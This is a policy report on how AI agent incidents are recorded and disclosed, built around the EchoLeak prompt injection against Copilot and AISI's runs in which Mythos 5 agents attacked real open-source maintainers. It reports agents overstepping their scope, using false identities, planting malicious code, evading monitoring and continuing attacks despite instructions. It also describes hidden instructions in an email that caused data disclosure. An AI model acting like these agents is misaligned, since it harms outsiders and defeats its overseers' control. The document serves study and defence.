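| Task authorised | Blank | Solve a challenge on a simulated network, using the internet to download tools |
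| Instructions | Blank | Some agents received the wrong prompt. No specific ban on deceiving people. Blank: wording |
| Outside material | An email with hidden instructions. Blank: a safe extract | Public web pages and a project that the agent wrongly linked to the task |
| Memory reads and writes | Blank | Notes and accounts left on GitHub, which later agents used. Blank: any internal memory |
| Reasoning | Blank | Short extracts. Unclear whether the model recognised that its targets were real |
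| Autonomy | No user action needed. Blank: intended approvals | Agents worked alone over many steps, with no monitoring built to watch them live |
| Tools | Could read the inbox and confidential data. Blank: tool list and calls | Internet, GitHub, email and a file-transfer service. Blank: full list and calls |
| Operating-system actions | Blank | No escape from the test environment. Blank: commands |
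| Identity and access | Blank | Accounts that the agents created under false identities |
| Delegation chain | Blank | AISI set the task. Blank: any sub-agents |
| Agents and architecture | Scaffolding that missed the attack. Blank: its design | Designed as independent agents. In practice, some cooperated |
| Messages between agents | Blank | Public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing accounts |
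| Trust boundaries | By implication, user requests trusted and email text not. Blank: actual settings | Real people and organisations out of scope. Blank: how the prompts set the scope |
| Boundary crossed | Copilot obeyed text from an outsider and disclosed data | Agents acted against outsiders, 19 times in 10 runs |
| Effects | Confidential data exposed in a demonstration. Blank: any real victims | No real-world harm found, some limited effects |
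| Containment | Microsoft fixed the fault. Blank: how, and the remaining risk | Maintainer refused. AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left |
| Confidence | Ezell and colleagues give the model's errors only as possibilities. Blank: who holds the logs | AISI calls its evidence on the agent's understanding mixed. Blank: how long it will keep the logs |

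Eight of the 19 EchoLeak rows are completely blank and none of the AISI rows are, mainly because of who held the evidence. AISI set the task, ran the agents and stored their transcripts, so it could answer almost every question. Usually the evidence is split between several parties, as it was with EchoLeak, where Microsoft had the scaffolding and the patch and the researchers had the email.

The form also fits EchoLeak less well because fields such as "time and session" are meant for a single event, while the public record describes a weakness that an attacker could use repeatedly. A report on the researchers' demonstration could have filled many of the rows, because the demonstration was a single run with a trajectory. A report should therefore state at the top whether it describes one run or a repeatable weakness. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a blank "victims" field means that nobody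 lost data or that nobody checked.

### What a defender can do with the EchoLeak record

A company that uses Copilot needs very little of the table. It can use the CVE number to find Microsoft's advisory and check the status of the fix. But it has to take the quality of the fix on trust. Ezell and colleagues say that judging the patch and measuring the remaining risk would require activity logs, the model's reasoning and the change log for Copilot's defences.

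A company that runs a different email agent can also use the report, because its agent may also read messages from strangers, open confidential files and send data out of the organisation. The company can remove one of those abilities, or require a person to approve any data sent outside. It can also plant harmless instructions in a test mailbox to see whether the agent follows them.

The company still can't tell whether its own filter would have stopped the original email, write a precise detection rule, or search old mail for earlier attempts. Ezell and colleagues point out that the kind of email that triggers this failure is "poorly characterized" in public. Because the model's name and version are blank, the company also doesn't know whether its own product contains the same model.

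Publishing the email would fill one of these gaps, but it would also give attackers a template. Filling other gaps would carry much less risk. For example, Microsoft could say whether, judging by the logs, the model probably missed the hidden commands or recognised them and obeyed. That would help other developers choose the right fix and would be of little use to an attacker.

### What a defender can do with the AISI record

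AISI's report is most useful to organisations that test agents, because it openly describes the institute's own mistakes. In some runs, the prompt wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. SC Media explains that AISI had given the prompt for one range to agents working on another, harder one. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Other testers can check their own set-ups for each of these faults without knowing the details of the attack.

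AISI says that it will now require teams to justify internet access, add monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Eurasia Review argues that an organisation should show that its new controls survived a comparable challenge, because a clean restart does not show that a failure is fixed. "Containment" in a report should include the result of such a test, or a blank if there isn't one yet.

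Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Those conditions matter a great deal, but they can't fully explain the attacks, because the large majority of runs went as AISI intended. The wrong prompt doesn't fully explain them either, because some agents attacked real targets even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

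Open-source maintainers can also learn from the record to open suspicious code only in an isolated environment and to give little weight to a new account that vouches for another new account. AISI's summary does not name the project or the people involved, and the technical report refers to them by labels such as "PERSON_C". The labels hid less than AISI may have hoped, since the argument took place on a public website and journalists later identified the project and the student. The labels also prevent other maintainers from checking whether the same accounts had approached them. To address this, AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had contacted.

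The report doesn't show how often a company's own agents might do this. Nor does it support a reliable comparison between models, because the runs were not independent trials. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. But some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's misbehaviour made the next agent's easier. AISI adds that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and that the configurations it tested are not on sale.

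Someone who first finds the case in a public database will learn much less. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) gives a start date of 26 July, a day later than AISI's. It lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as harmed although, according to its own description, no resulting real-world harm was identified. The cases it suggests as similar, based on their text, include a fatal accident with a factory robot and a dispute over defamatory search suggestions. The most useful part of the entry for an investigator is the link to AISI's technical report.

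### Filling a blank three months later

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. If the agent had believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, clearer information about the test might have stopped it. In November, a team at AISI reported on this question after studying the complete transcripts, including the reasoning the model wrote as it worked.

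Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, resumed the run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In separate continuations, they either let the model carry on with the task or asked it direct questions. With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered a direct question by saying that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. When left to carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

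These results suggest that an honest mistake does not fully explain the model's behaviour. Its written reasoning often contained poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The team counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

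The November findings suggest that an agent's correct answer about what is in scope is weak evidence of what it will do, so a company that has read only the August record might put too much trust in questioning its agent before letting it work. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they told the team, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, it found a clear gap in just three models.

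None of this would have been possible with the August summary alone. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group worked from redacted versions. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for a separate review. An outside review matters because AISI has so far been investigating its own incident with the company that made the model.

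The records have also helped with testing newer models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a test that AISI built from recent cases of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out complete attacks on simulated open-source projects when its cyber classifiers were off.

### How complete are disclosures in general?

AISI's report is unusually full. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specialises in AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October 2026. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026 and range from agents escaping their test environments to attacks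 on software supply chains.

Companies fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 of the 59 incidents (24%). They revealed the exact model and version in about seven (12%), so in most cases another company could not check whether it was running the same one. Manifold also found that 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-ups, which include the model and version, system prompts and reasoning settings, were not fully public.

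IT Brew does not explain who judged the disclosures or what counted as full, and the two worked records show that these choices could change the ratings. AISI named its models and said the classifiers were off, but the remaining settings are blank in the table. It listed several contributing causes without claiming to know how much each mattered. A strict judge could mark AISI down on both measures, even though its report is one of the most informative available.

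Incident totals also depend on what is counted. The AI Incident Database lists AISI's July runs as one entry, but they could also count as 10 runs or 19 actions. Counting actions would give AISI's disclosure 19 times the weight of one from a company that reported a single action. Parnes, an executive at another security company, counts roughly 30 accounts that four leading AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. By his own wider tally, there are probably more than 80 such cases.

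The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days. AISI took 10 days, from 25 July to its announcement on 4 August. The true median for all incidents is probably longer, because the ledger can't include undisclosed ones. Recent cases make this bias worse, since an incident from September 2026 could appear in the ledger only if someone disclosed it within about two months.

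The seventy days also combine the time a company takes to notice an event with the time it then takes to tell others. Parnes says that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. Better monitoring would speed up detection, while a reporting deadline would affect only the time between detection and notification. A ledger with separate dates for the first action, the discovery, the first private warning and the public report would show which delay was longer.

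Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but accepted that the right interval depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the vulnerability. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said that companies may need to contact users of the affected software before publishing. Manifold's median measures only the time to publication, so some users may have received a warning much earlier, as GitHub did from AISI.

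## How do existing report formats differ, and can they be exchanged?

Someone who finds a flaw shared by many agents may have to report it to several developers, a security agency and a public database, each with its own form. The forms differ in the facts they collect and the words they use for them, so a single report cannot currently serve all of them.

### Twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve systems: four forms from AI developers (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google), three from security organisations, four from AI databases and flaw-reporting schemes, and the OECD's common framework. The OECD framework is a list of questions without a public form, though some governments, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally.

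The table shows seven of the 12. The last row is FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues designed after the survey. A bug bounty scheme pays people who report security faults. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps suppliers and researchers agree on how to disclose a vulnerability. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
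|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty form | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any AI system | 15 | 53 | No |
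| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD framework | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 29 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

The three existing systems marked "Yes" are the only ones of the 12 that accept anonymous reports. Total fields range from 7 to 53.

Nine of the 12 systems offer a route to publication, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or is about to, though recipients said they need this information to set priorities.

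Scope also causes confusion. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three and sends reports about prohibited content elsewhere. Someone who sees an agent obey a hidden instruction must work out which category Google would use before reporting it.

Systems also differ in whether they classify reports by the type of flaw, the attacker's tactics, the effect on the computer system or the harm to people. EchoLeak could be labelled "prompt injection" in one database, "loss of confidentiality" in another and "privacy harm" in a third. All three labels are correct, but a program that compares labels would not match the three reports to the same event.

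### One form for several recipients

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the design of FLARE-AI. Fourteen of the experts were academics and nine worked for AI developers, and most of the organisations were in North America or Europe. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers also tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

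FLARE-AI has eight steps and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve real or synthetic child sexual abuse material?

If a reporter answers "yes" to the third question, the normal process stops and the reporter is directed to the appropriate authorities. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when done to report a fault. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

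The first two answers determine whether the reporter completes a form for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Every form requires a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional. Other questions appear only when relevant, so a reporter sees questions about an attacker's aims and access only if malicious use is plausible. When the reporter selects an AI system, the form also displays the developer's usage policies and suggests where to send the report.

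The finished report is available in JSON, a common text format that stores data as labelled values, and in JSON-LD, which adds links that define the labels. These links let a program match records of the same model even if one database labels it a "product" and another a "system". The reporter can download the file without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Some recipients can import the file directly into their software, and others receive an email. Longpre and colleagues report that several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI.

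The two opening questions, about harm and intent, suit ordinary software better than agents. A near miss gets a "no" to the first question, so it is grouped with weaknesses that nobody has ever triggered. The second question establishes whether an attacker *could* use the flaw, which is true of most agent flaws, but not whether an attacker took part in the event. No attacker directed the Mythos 5 agent that tried to plant malicious code, but a reporter could reasonably answer "yes" because criminals would like an agent that does this. Adding a fourth question, "Did an outsider direct the agent?", with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", would fix this problem.

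Nobody has measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination. The designers used early sessions to fix confusing terms and add missing "unknown" options, but the sessions did not compare the form with existing ones. Easier reporting could even slow recipients down. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood the system. A fair trial would have people report the same flaws through FLARE-AI and existing forms, then record how long each report took, what it left out and how soon the right team acted on it.

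### The OECD framework and the standards based on it

The OECD's 29 criteria are most detailed on consequences. They cover the people harmed, the industry, the effect on human rights and critical infrastructure, and how widely organisations had deployed the system. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's role in the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional.

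The framework includes a few of the agent fields in the combined table. A reporter can tick a box if several AI systems interacted and add a short explanation. A four-level scale for autonomy runs from "human support" to "human-out-of-the-loop", but it records the *maximum* level, so a payment that a clerk approved would get the same value as one that nobody saw if the agent could have acted alone in both cases. The framework has no separate fields for tool calls, memory or delegation.

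ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned these criteria into a technical specification in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a "common container", a general record for any AI incident. Its 30 fields are the OECD's 29 plus a version number for the format. Eight are mandatory, for the same reason. Part 1 of the series sets out a framework for many kinds of container, and Part 3 covers a security container, so Part 2 should not be judged as a format for attacks on agents, though companies may well use it as one.

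ETSI's specification needs corrections before two companies could rely on it to exchange files. The printed schema, the set of rules a program uses to check a record, is missing commas and has placeholders where addresses should be. The written instructions let a reporter choose several types of harm, but the schema accepts only one. The instructions also allow answers outside the printed lists, which the schema would reject. The severity scale lists "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level. A programmer could fix these mistakes quickly, but two programmers might fix them differently, and then each company's software could reject the other's files.

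The international standard ISO/IEC 25870 is at an earlier stage. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, its project editor, Garris, says that the OECD asked the responsible ISO/IEC committee to turn the OECD's framework into a standard, and that work began in July 2025. The undated slides describe a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The elements may still change, because the text has to go through a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft before publication.

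The ISO draft is meant to remain compatible with the OECD framework, so it should include at least the same information about agents. But it defines an incident more broadly, as any event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm", and near misses are added in a note. If a clerk stopped an agent from paying a fraudster, the event would be a hazard under the OECD framework and an incident under the ISO draft. Two countries using these different definitions could therefore publish very different incident totals, even if their forms were nearly identical and they experienced the same events.

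The standard will also leave others to decide who must report, to whom, and which events qualify. Garris lists these among the matters outside the standard's scope. A company could therefore comply with it without ever sending a report.

### Two formats from computer security

Security teams already exchange information in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard from OASIS. A STIX file consists of linked objects, such as an attacker, a vulnerability, an email and a detection rule. The format suits the parts of an agent attack that resemble ordinary hacking. For EchoLeak, a STIX file could link the malicious email to the CVE number and to a rule for finding similar emails. STIX can also record commands run on a computer, and authors can attach a confidence score to individual claims.

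STIX is poorly suited to describing the agent itself. In STIX, a "tool" is legitimate software that an attacker uses, while an agent's tools are whatever it can call to do its job. A program that matched the two by name could list a company's own email reader as one of the attacker's tools. The incident object in version 2.1 holds little more than a name and a description. Users can define extensions, but the sender and recipient have to agree on what the extensions mean.

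VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which the telecoms company Verizon created to study data breaches, is closer to a questionnaire. Analysts choose from lists to record who acted, what they did, which assets they affected, and whether the assets lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. They can also mark an event as a near miss. Pustozerova and colleagues cite VERIS as an example of a format whose broad categories protect privacy.

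Its actor categories are outsiders, insiders and business partners. An agent that oversteps its task without being told to fits none of them. An analyst could list the employee who started the agent as an insider who made an error, but that would assign blame before anyone had read the agent's trajectory.

The next table compares the formats on 12 of the 19 fields in the combined table. "Text only" means a reporter can write the information in a description, but a program cannot search for it reliably.

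| Field | FLARE-AI | OECD and ETSI | STIX 2.1 | VERIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system version | Yes | Yes, optional | Yes | Text only |
| Time and session | Time and session identifier | Date of first occurrence | Exact times | Times of the main stages |
| Outside material | Attached evidence | Link to evidence | Emails, files and web addresses | Text only |
| Autonomy | Text only | Maximum level | Text only | Text only |
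| Tools | Text only | Text only | Software, but not an agent's calls | Text only |
| Operating-system actions | Text only | Text only | Yes | Broad categories |
| Identity and access | Attacker's access | Text only | User accounts | Type of actor |
| Agents and architecture | Text only | Tick box and short note | Text only | Text only |
| Boundary crossed | Policy that the flaw may violate | Text only | Text only | Text only |
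| Effects | Yes | Yes, in most detail | Text only | Yes |
| Containment | Text only | Broad categories | Recommended actions | Timing and corrective actions |
| Confidence | Text only | Text only | Score for each claim | One overall rating |

None of the formats has a dedicated field for the other seven: the authorised task, the instructions, memory reads and writes, reasoning, the delegation chain, messages between agents, and trust boundaries. These include most of the fields that distinguish an agent's trajectory from an ordinary software fault.

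A new format for agents would add a thirteenth form to the 12 that reporters already find confusing. A small set of agent fields that fits inside the existing formats would be easier to adopt. ETSI's framework was made for such additions, and STIX and JSON-LD also allow them.

### A record that a machine can read

This invented record shows how such an addition could work. A company's invoice agent reads an email with hidden instructions that give new bank details for a supplier, and saves the details to its memory. Two days later, a second agent prepares a payment to the false account, and a clerk refuses it.

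Labels beginning with "schema" or "flare" follow the example that Longpre and colleagues published. Labels beginning with "agent" are invented. The record omits the opening block that would link each label to its definition.

```json
{
  "@type": "flare:AIFlawReport",
  "schema:name": "Invoice agent nearly paid a false account",
  "schema:description": "Hidden text in an email changed a supplier's bank details. A clerk refused the payment.",
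  "schema:dateCreated": "2026-11-05T14:20:00Z",
  "flare:aiSystem": [{
    "@type": "schema:SoftwareApplication",
    "name": "Example Invoice Agent",
    "version": "4.2"
  }],
  "flare:classification": {
    "flare:realWorldHarm": false,
    "flare:maliciousUse": true,
    "flare:csamInvolved": false
  },
  "agent:outcome": "near miss",
  "agent:directedByOutsider": "yes",
  "agent:memoryWrite": {
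    "time": "2026-11-03T09:12:00Z",
    "source": "incoming email",
    "content": "bank details of one supplier"
  },
  "agent:delegationChain": ["accounts manager", "invoice agent", "payment agent"],
  "agent:toolCalls": ["read_email", "write_memory", "prepare_payment"],
  "agent:approval": {
    "designed": "clerk approves each payment",
    "actual": "clerk refused"
  },
  "agent:boundaryCrossed": "email text treated as an instruction",
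  "agent:containment": "false entry deleted; other entries unchecked",
  "agent:confidence": { "cause": "medium", "effects": "high" }
}
```

A recipient whose software supports only FLARE-AI's labels could still read the title, description, system and classification. If the software also supported the agent labels, the recipient could search for every case in which a memory entry came from an email and led to a payment. The record omits the malicious text and the account number, so the company could send it to strangers without giving them a working copy of the attack.

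Converting the record to ETSI's format would lose much of this. The title, description and version have obvious places. Severity would become "hazard", and a tick would show that more than one AI system was involved. The memory entry, the delegation chain and the tool calls would have to go into "additional information" as ordinary prose. A person could still read them, but a program could no longer sort or count them, and converting the record back would not restore the original labels.

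Longpre and colleagues say FLARE-AI reports can be converted to and from several established formats. That is plausible for facts that both formats include. Other facts may be lost, so it is sensible to send the original report with the converted version. FLARE-AI's JSON-LD files include a copy of the raw report.

Even a perfect conversion between formats does not remove differences in what databases count as an incident. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIAAIC Repository listed smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre as an AI incident. The turbines powered AI, but no AI system caused the smog. Anyone who merges that repository with a stricter one should first check which kinds of event each includes, or the combined total will have no clear meaning.

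### What the law requires

Legal reporting rules have their own triggers, and most depend on serious harm. The table covers two European instruments and two American state laws.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
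| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | Not on their own |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception |
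| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | Much as in California |

Under **Article 73**, the company that puts a high-risk AI system on the market (the provider) reports to a national authority. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The European Commission's draft guidance came with a template for these reports, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD framework, so the contents may come to resemble the OECD's list.

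The guidance treats "malfunction" broadly, with examples that include wrong classifications, a sharp fall in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton, another law firm. But the duty applies only if the malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent is not enough. EchoLeak, as researchers demonstrated it, would therefore fall outside Article 73 even if Copilot were a high-risk system.

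The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues treat the reporting duty as already in force. If they are right, companies in late 2026 must report incidents involving high-risk systems before they have to meet the main rules for such systems, so a cautious company would prepare to report now.

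At least one company, OpenAI, seems to have taken the cautious course by filing a serious incident report that the AI Act may not have required. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from an article on a training company's website, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 of the Act requires them to report incidents. Commitment 9 of the Code covers the dates of an incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the response and an analysis of the causes. Pustozerova and colleagues call the commitment the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. The chain of events is the closest that any of these legal rules come to covering an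 agent's trajectory.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out a schedule that continues after the first report. The company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This suits agents well, because their failures can take months to explain.

Commitment 9 also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer may therefore have to report a compromise before anyone is physically harmed. Near misses do not require a report on their own, but a developer that reports a serious incident should include data on related near misses that its monitoring has detected.

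Most of the Act's remaining rules, including the Commission's enforcement powers, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. Pustozerova and colleagues write that, under the recent amendments, a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

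California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. None of the agent fields is compulsory. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The Mythos 5 agent's use of false identities would not qualify, because the agent deceived an outside maintainer rather than its developer.

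The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour limit is shorter than California's usual 15 days, but the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Article 73's 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

None of the four rules would require a report of the invented invoice case. They probably would not require one even if the clerk had approved the payment, because losing the value of one invoice is unlikely to count as serious harm to property, and an invoice agent is not obviously a high-risk system. Laws of this kind will produce reports on some of the worst events, but very few on the everyday attacks and near misses that other companies could learn from most easily.

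### One system and one occurrence

Agents that work together pose another problem for Article 73. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the Commission's draft guidance assumes each incident is a single occurrence caused by one AI system. They raised the same objection in the public consultation, which closed in November 2025.

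Their first example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. No single algorithm had malfunctioned. Their second is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. They also mention a cyberattack in which a state-linked group split its work into small tasks for Anthropic's Claude. Each task looked harmless alone, so no single event was clearly reportable.

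The objection is strongest when agents from different companies interact. Suppose one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent push each other into a damaging contract. Each provider can truthfully say that its own system worked as designed, and the contract may go unreported. The OECD's definition avoids this problem because an incident can be a "series of events" involving "one or more" AI systems.

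The examples support the argument less well than they first appear to. Higher fuel prices are an economic loss, and Article 73 might not cover them even if a single algorithm had caused them. The Claude case involved a general-purpose model, so Commitment 9, which expressly covers cyberattacks, is more relevant. The Act also includes harm that an AI system causes *indirectly*, so some harm that results from a chain of events could count. Fernández Ashman and colleagues call the guidelines legally binding from August 2026, but the Commission's guidelines normally explain the law without adding to it. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes a related set as not binding.

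As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have answered the objection or issued final guidance on Article 73. Its related May 2026 draft on which systems count as high-risk might help. Under that draft, several linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose count as a single system, as Mondaq explains. If the Commission applied the same approach to incident reports, a failure between a company's own agents would be a failure of one system. This would not help with agents from separate companies that only interact in a market.

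Two changes to the reporting template would deal with much of the problem. The template could let a provider list other AI systems that took part, even if it does not know who runs them, and give a start and end date instead of a single moment. Authorities could then match reports that two companies filed separately about the same interaction.

That would still depend on at least one provider deciding it had something to report. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore also want something the draft does not provide, a structured way for users, researchers, civil society groups and whistleblowers to submit reports. These people may see the combined effect of several agents when no single provider can.

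## How are near misses collected, and why would anyone report one?

When a clerk stops an agent from paying a fraudster, the company loses nothing and probably has no legal duty to report. Other companies will learn from the event only if someone recognises it as a near miss and chooses to tell them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. He argues that breaches get into the news anyway, but that nobody publishes cases where an agent tried to cross a boundary and failed.

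### Where near misses are seen

Victims complain about incidents. A near miss has no victim, so someone has to find it in the records or happen to be watching.

Developers and the companies that run agents see the most because they can monitor an agent's reasoning and tool calls. A near miss usually appears there as a blocked action. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies' October 2026 practices on control incidents advise operators to keep rejected actions and tool calls as evidence. This is good advice, since a blocked call can look like any other error and operators could easily delete it. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch. An agent that opens one has gone outside its task, even if it found nothing of value.

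Most of the public cases come from evaluations. Parnes counts roughly 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, and all of them concern training or evaluation. Like the UK tests, these cases are a poor guide to ordinary use.

Users and bystanders also notice problems, though they may not know what caused them. In the UK tests, the student who recognised the malicious code did not know that an AI agent had written it. Someone in his position might report a human attacker or not make a report at all.

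The outside systems that an agent touches keep their own logs, which are useful because the agent did not write them. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In a reader's comment below CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Justin Philip Flores describes another case, in which a firewall gave the first sign of an escape by Alibaba's agent ROME. Alibaba's researchers at first took the escape for an ordinary break-in, and identified the agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps to their training records.

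Another agent may also be the first to receive a bad instruction. For example, a payment agent could refuse a request from an invoice agent, or one model could monitor another's work. The US agencies warn that a monitored agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor. They recommend having people verify the important facts and using models from a different family as a cross-check.

Evidence of a near miss is often split between the agent's vendor and its customer. Parnes notes that when a vendor hosts an agent, the trajectory stays with the vendor, while the customer holds the logs of the systems where the agent acted. If the agent tries to open a payroll folder and the storage service blocks the request, the vendor's log may show only a failed call. The customer's log shows which folder the agent tried to open, but not why. Both companies may miss the incident unless they compare records.

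### How long discovery takes

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents. Anthropic took 72 days to notice a false police tip, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. Parnes says Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. The last three figures measure discovery, notification and confirmation respectively, so averaging them would make no sense. They also come from a security executive's summary of other companies' disclosures.

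The delays matter because logs expire. Parnes says companies typically keep audit logs for 90 days. A victim that learned of a breach on day 84 would have six days left to save the evidence from the first day. A victim that learned of it after four months would have lost that evidence about a month earlier.

All of these cases reached an outsider who could have complained. Near misses probably take longer to become known, and many will never be known.

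### The SAFE proposal

The most detailed plan for collecting near misses is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on 4 August 2026. Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, days after the Hugging Face attack became public, to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation for open-source software, now runs the alliance. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors.

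According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would agree to report any case in which an AI system:

- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation.

SAFE members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An agent's belief that its target was simulated may explain an incident, but the member still has to report it. This rule avoids a difficulty with control incidents, which depend on whether an adversary directed the agent, because a member could report first and work out the cause later.

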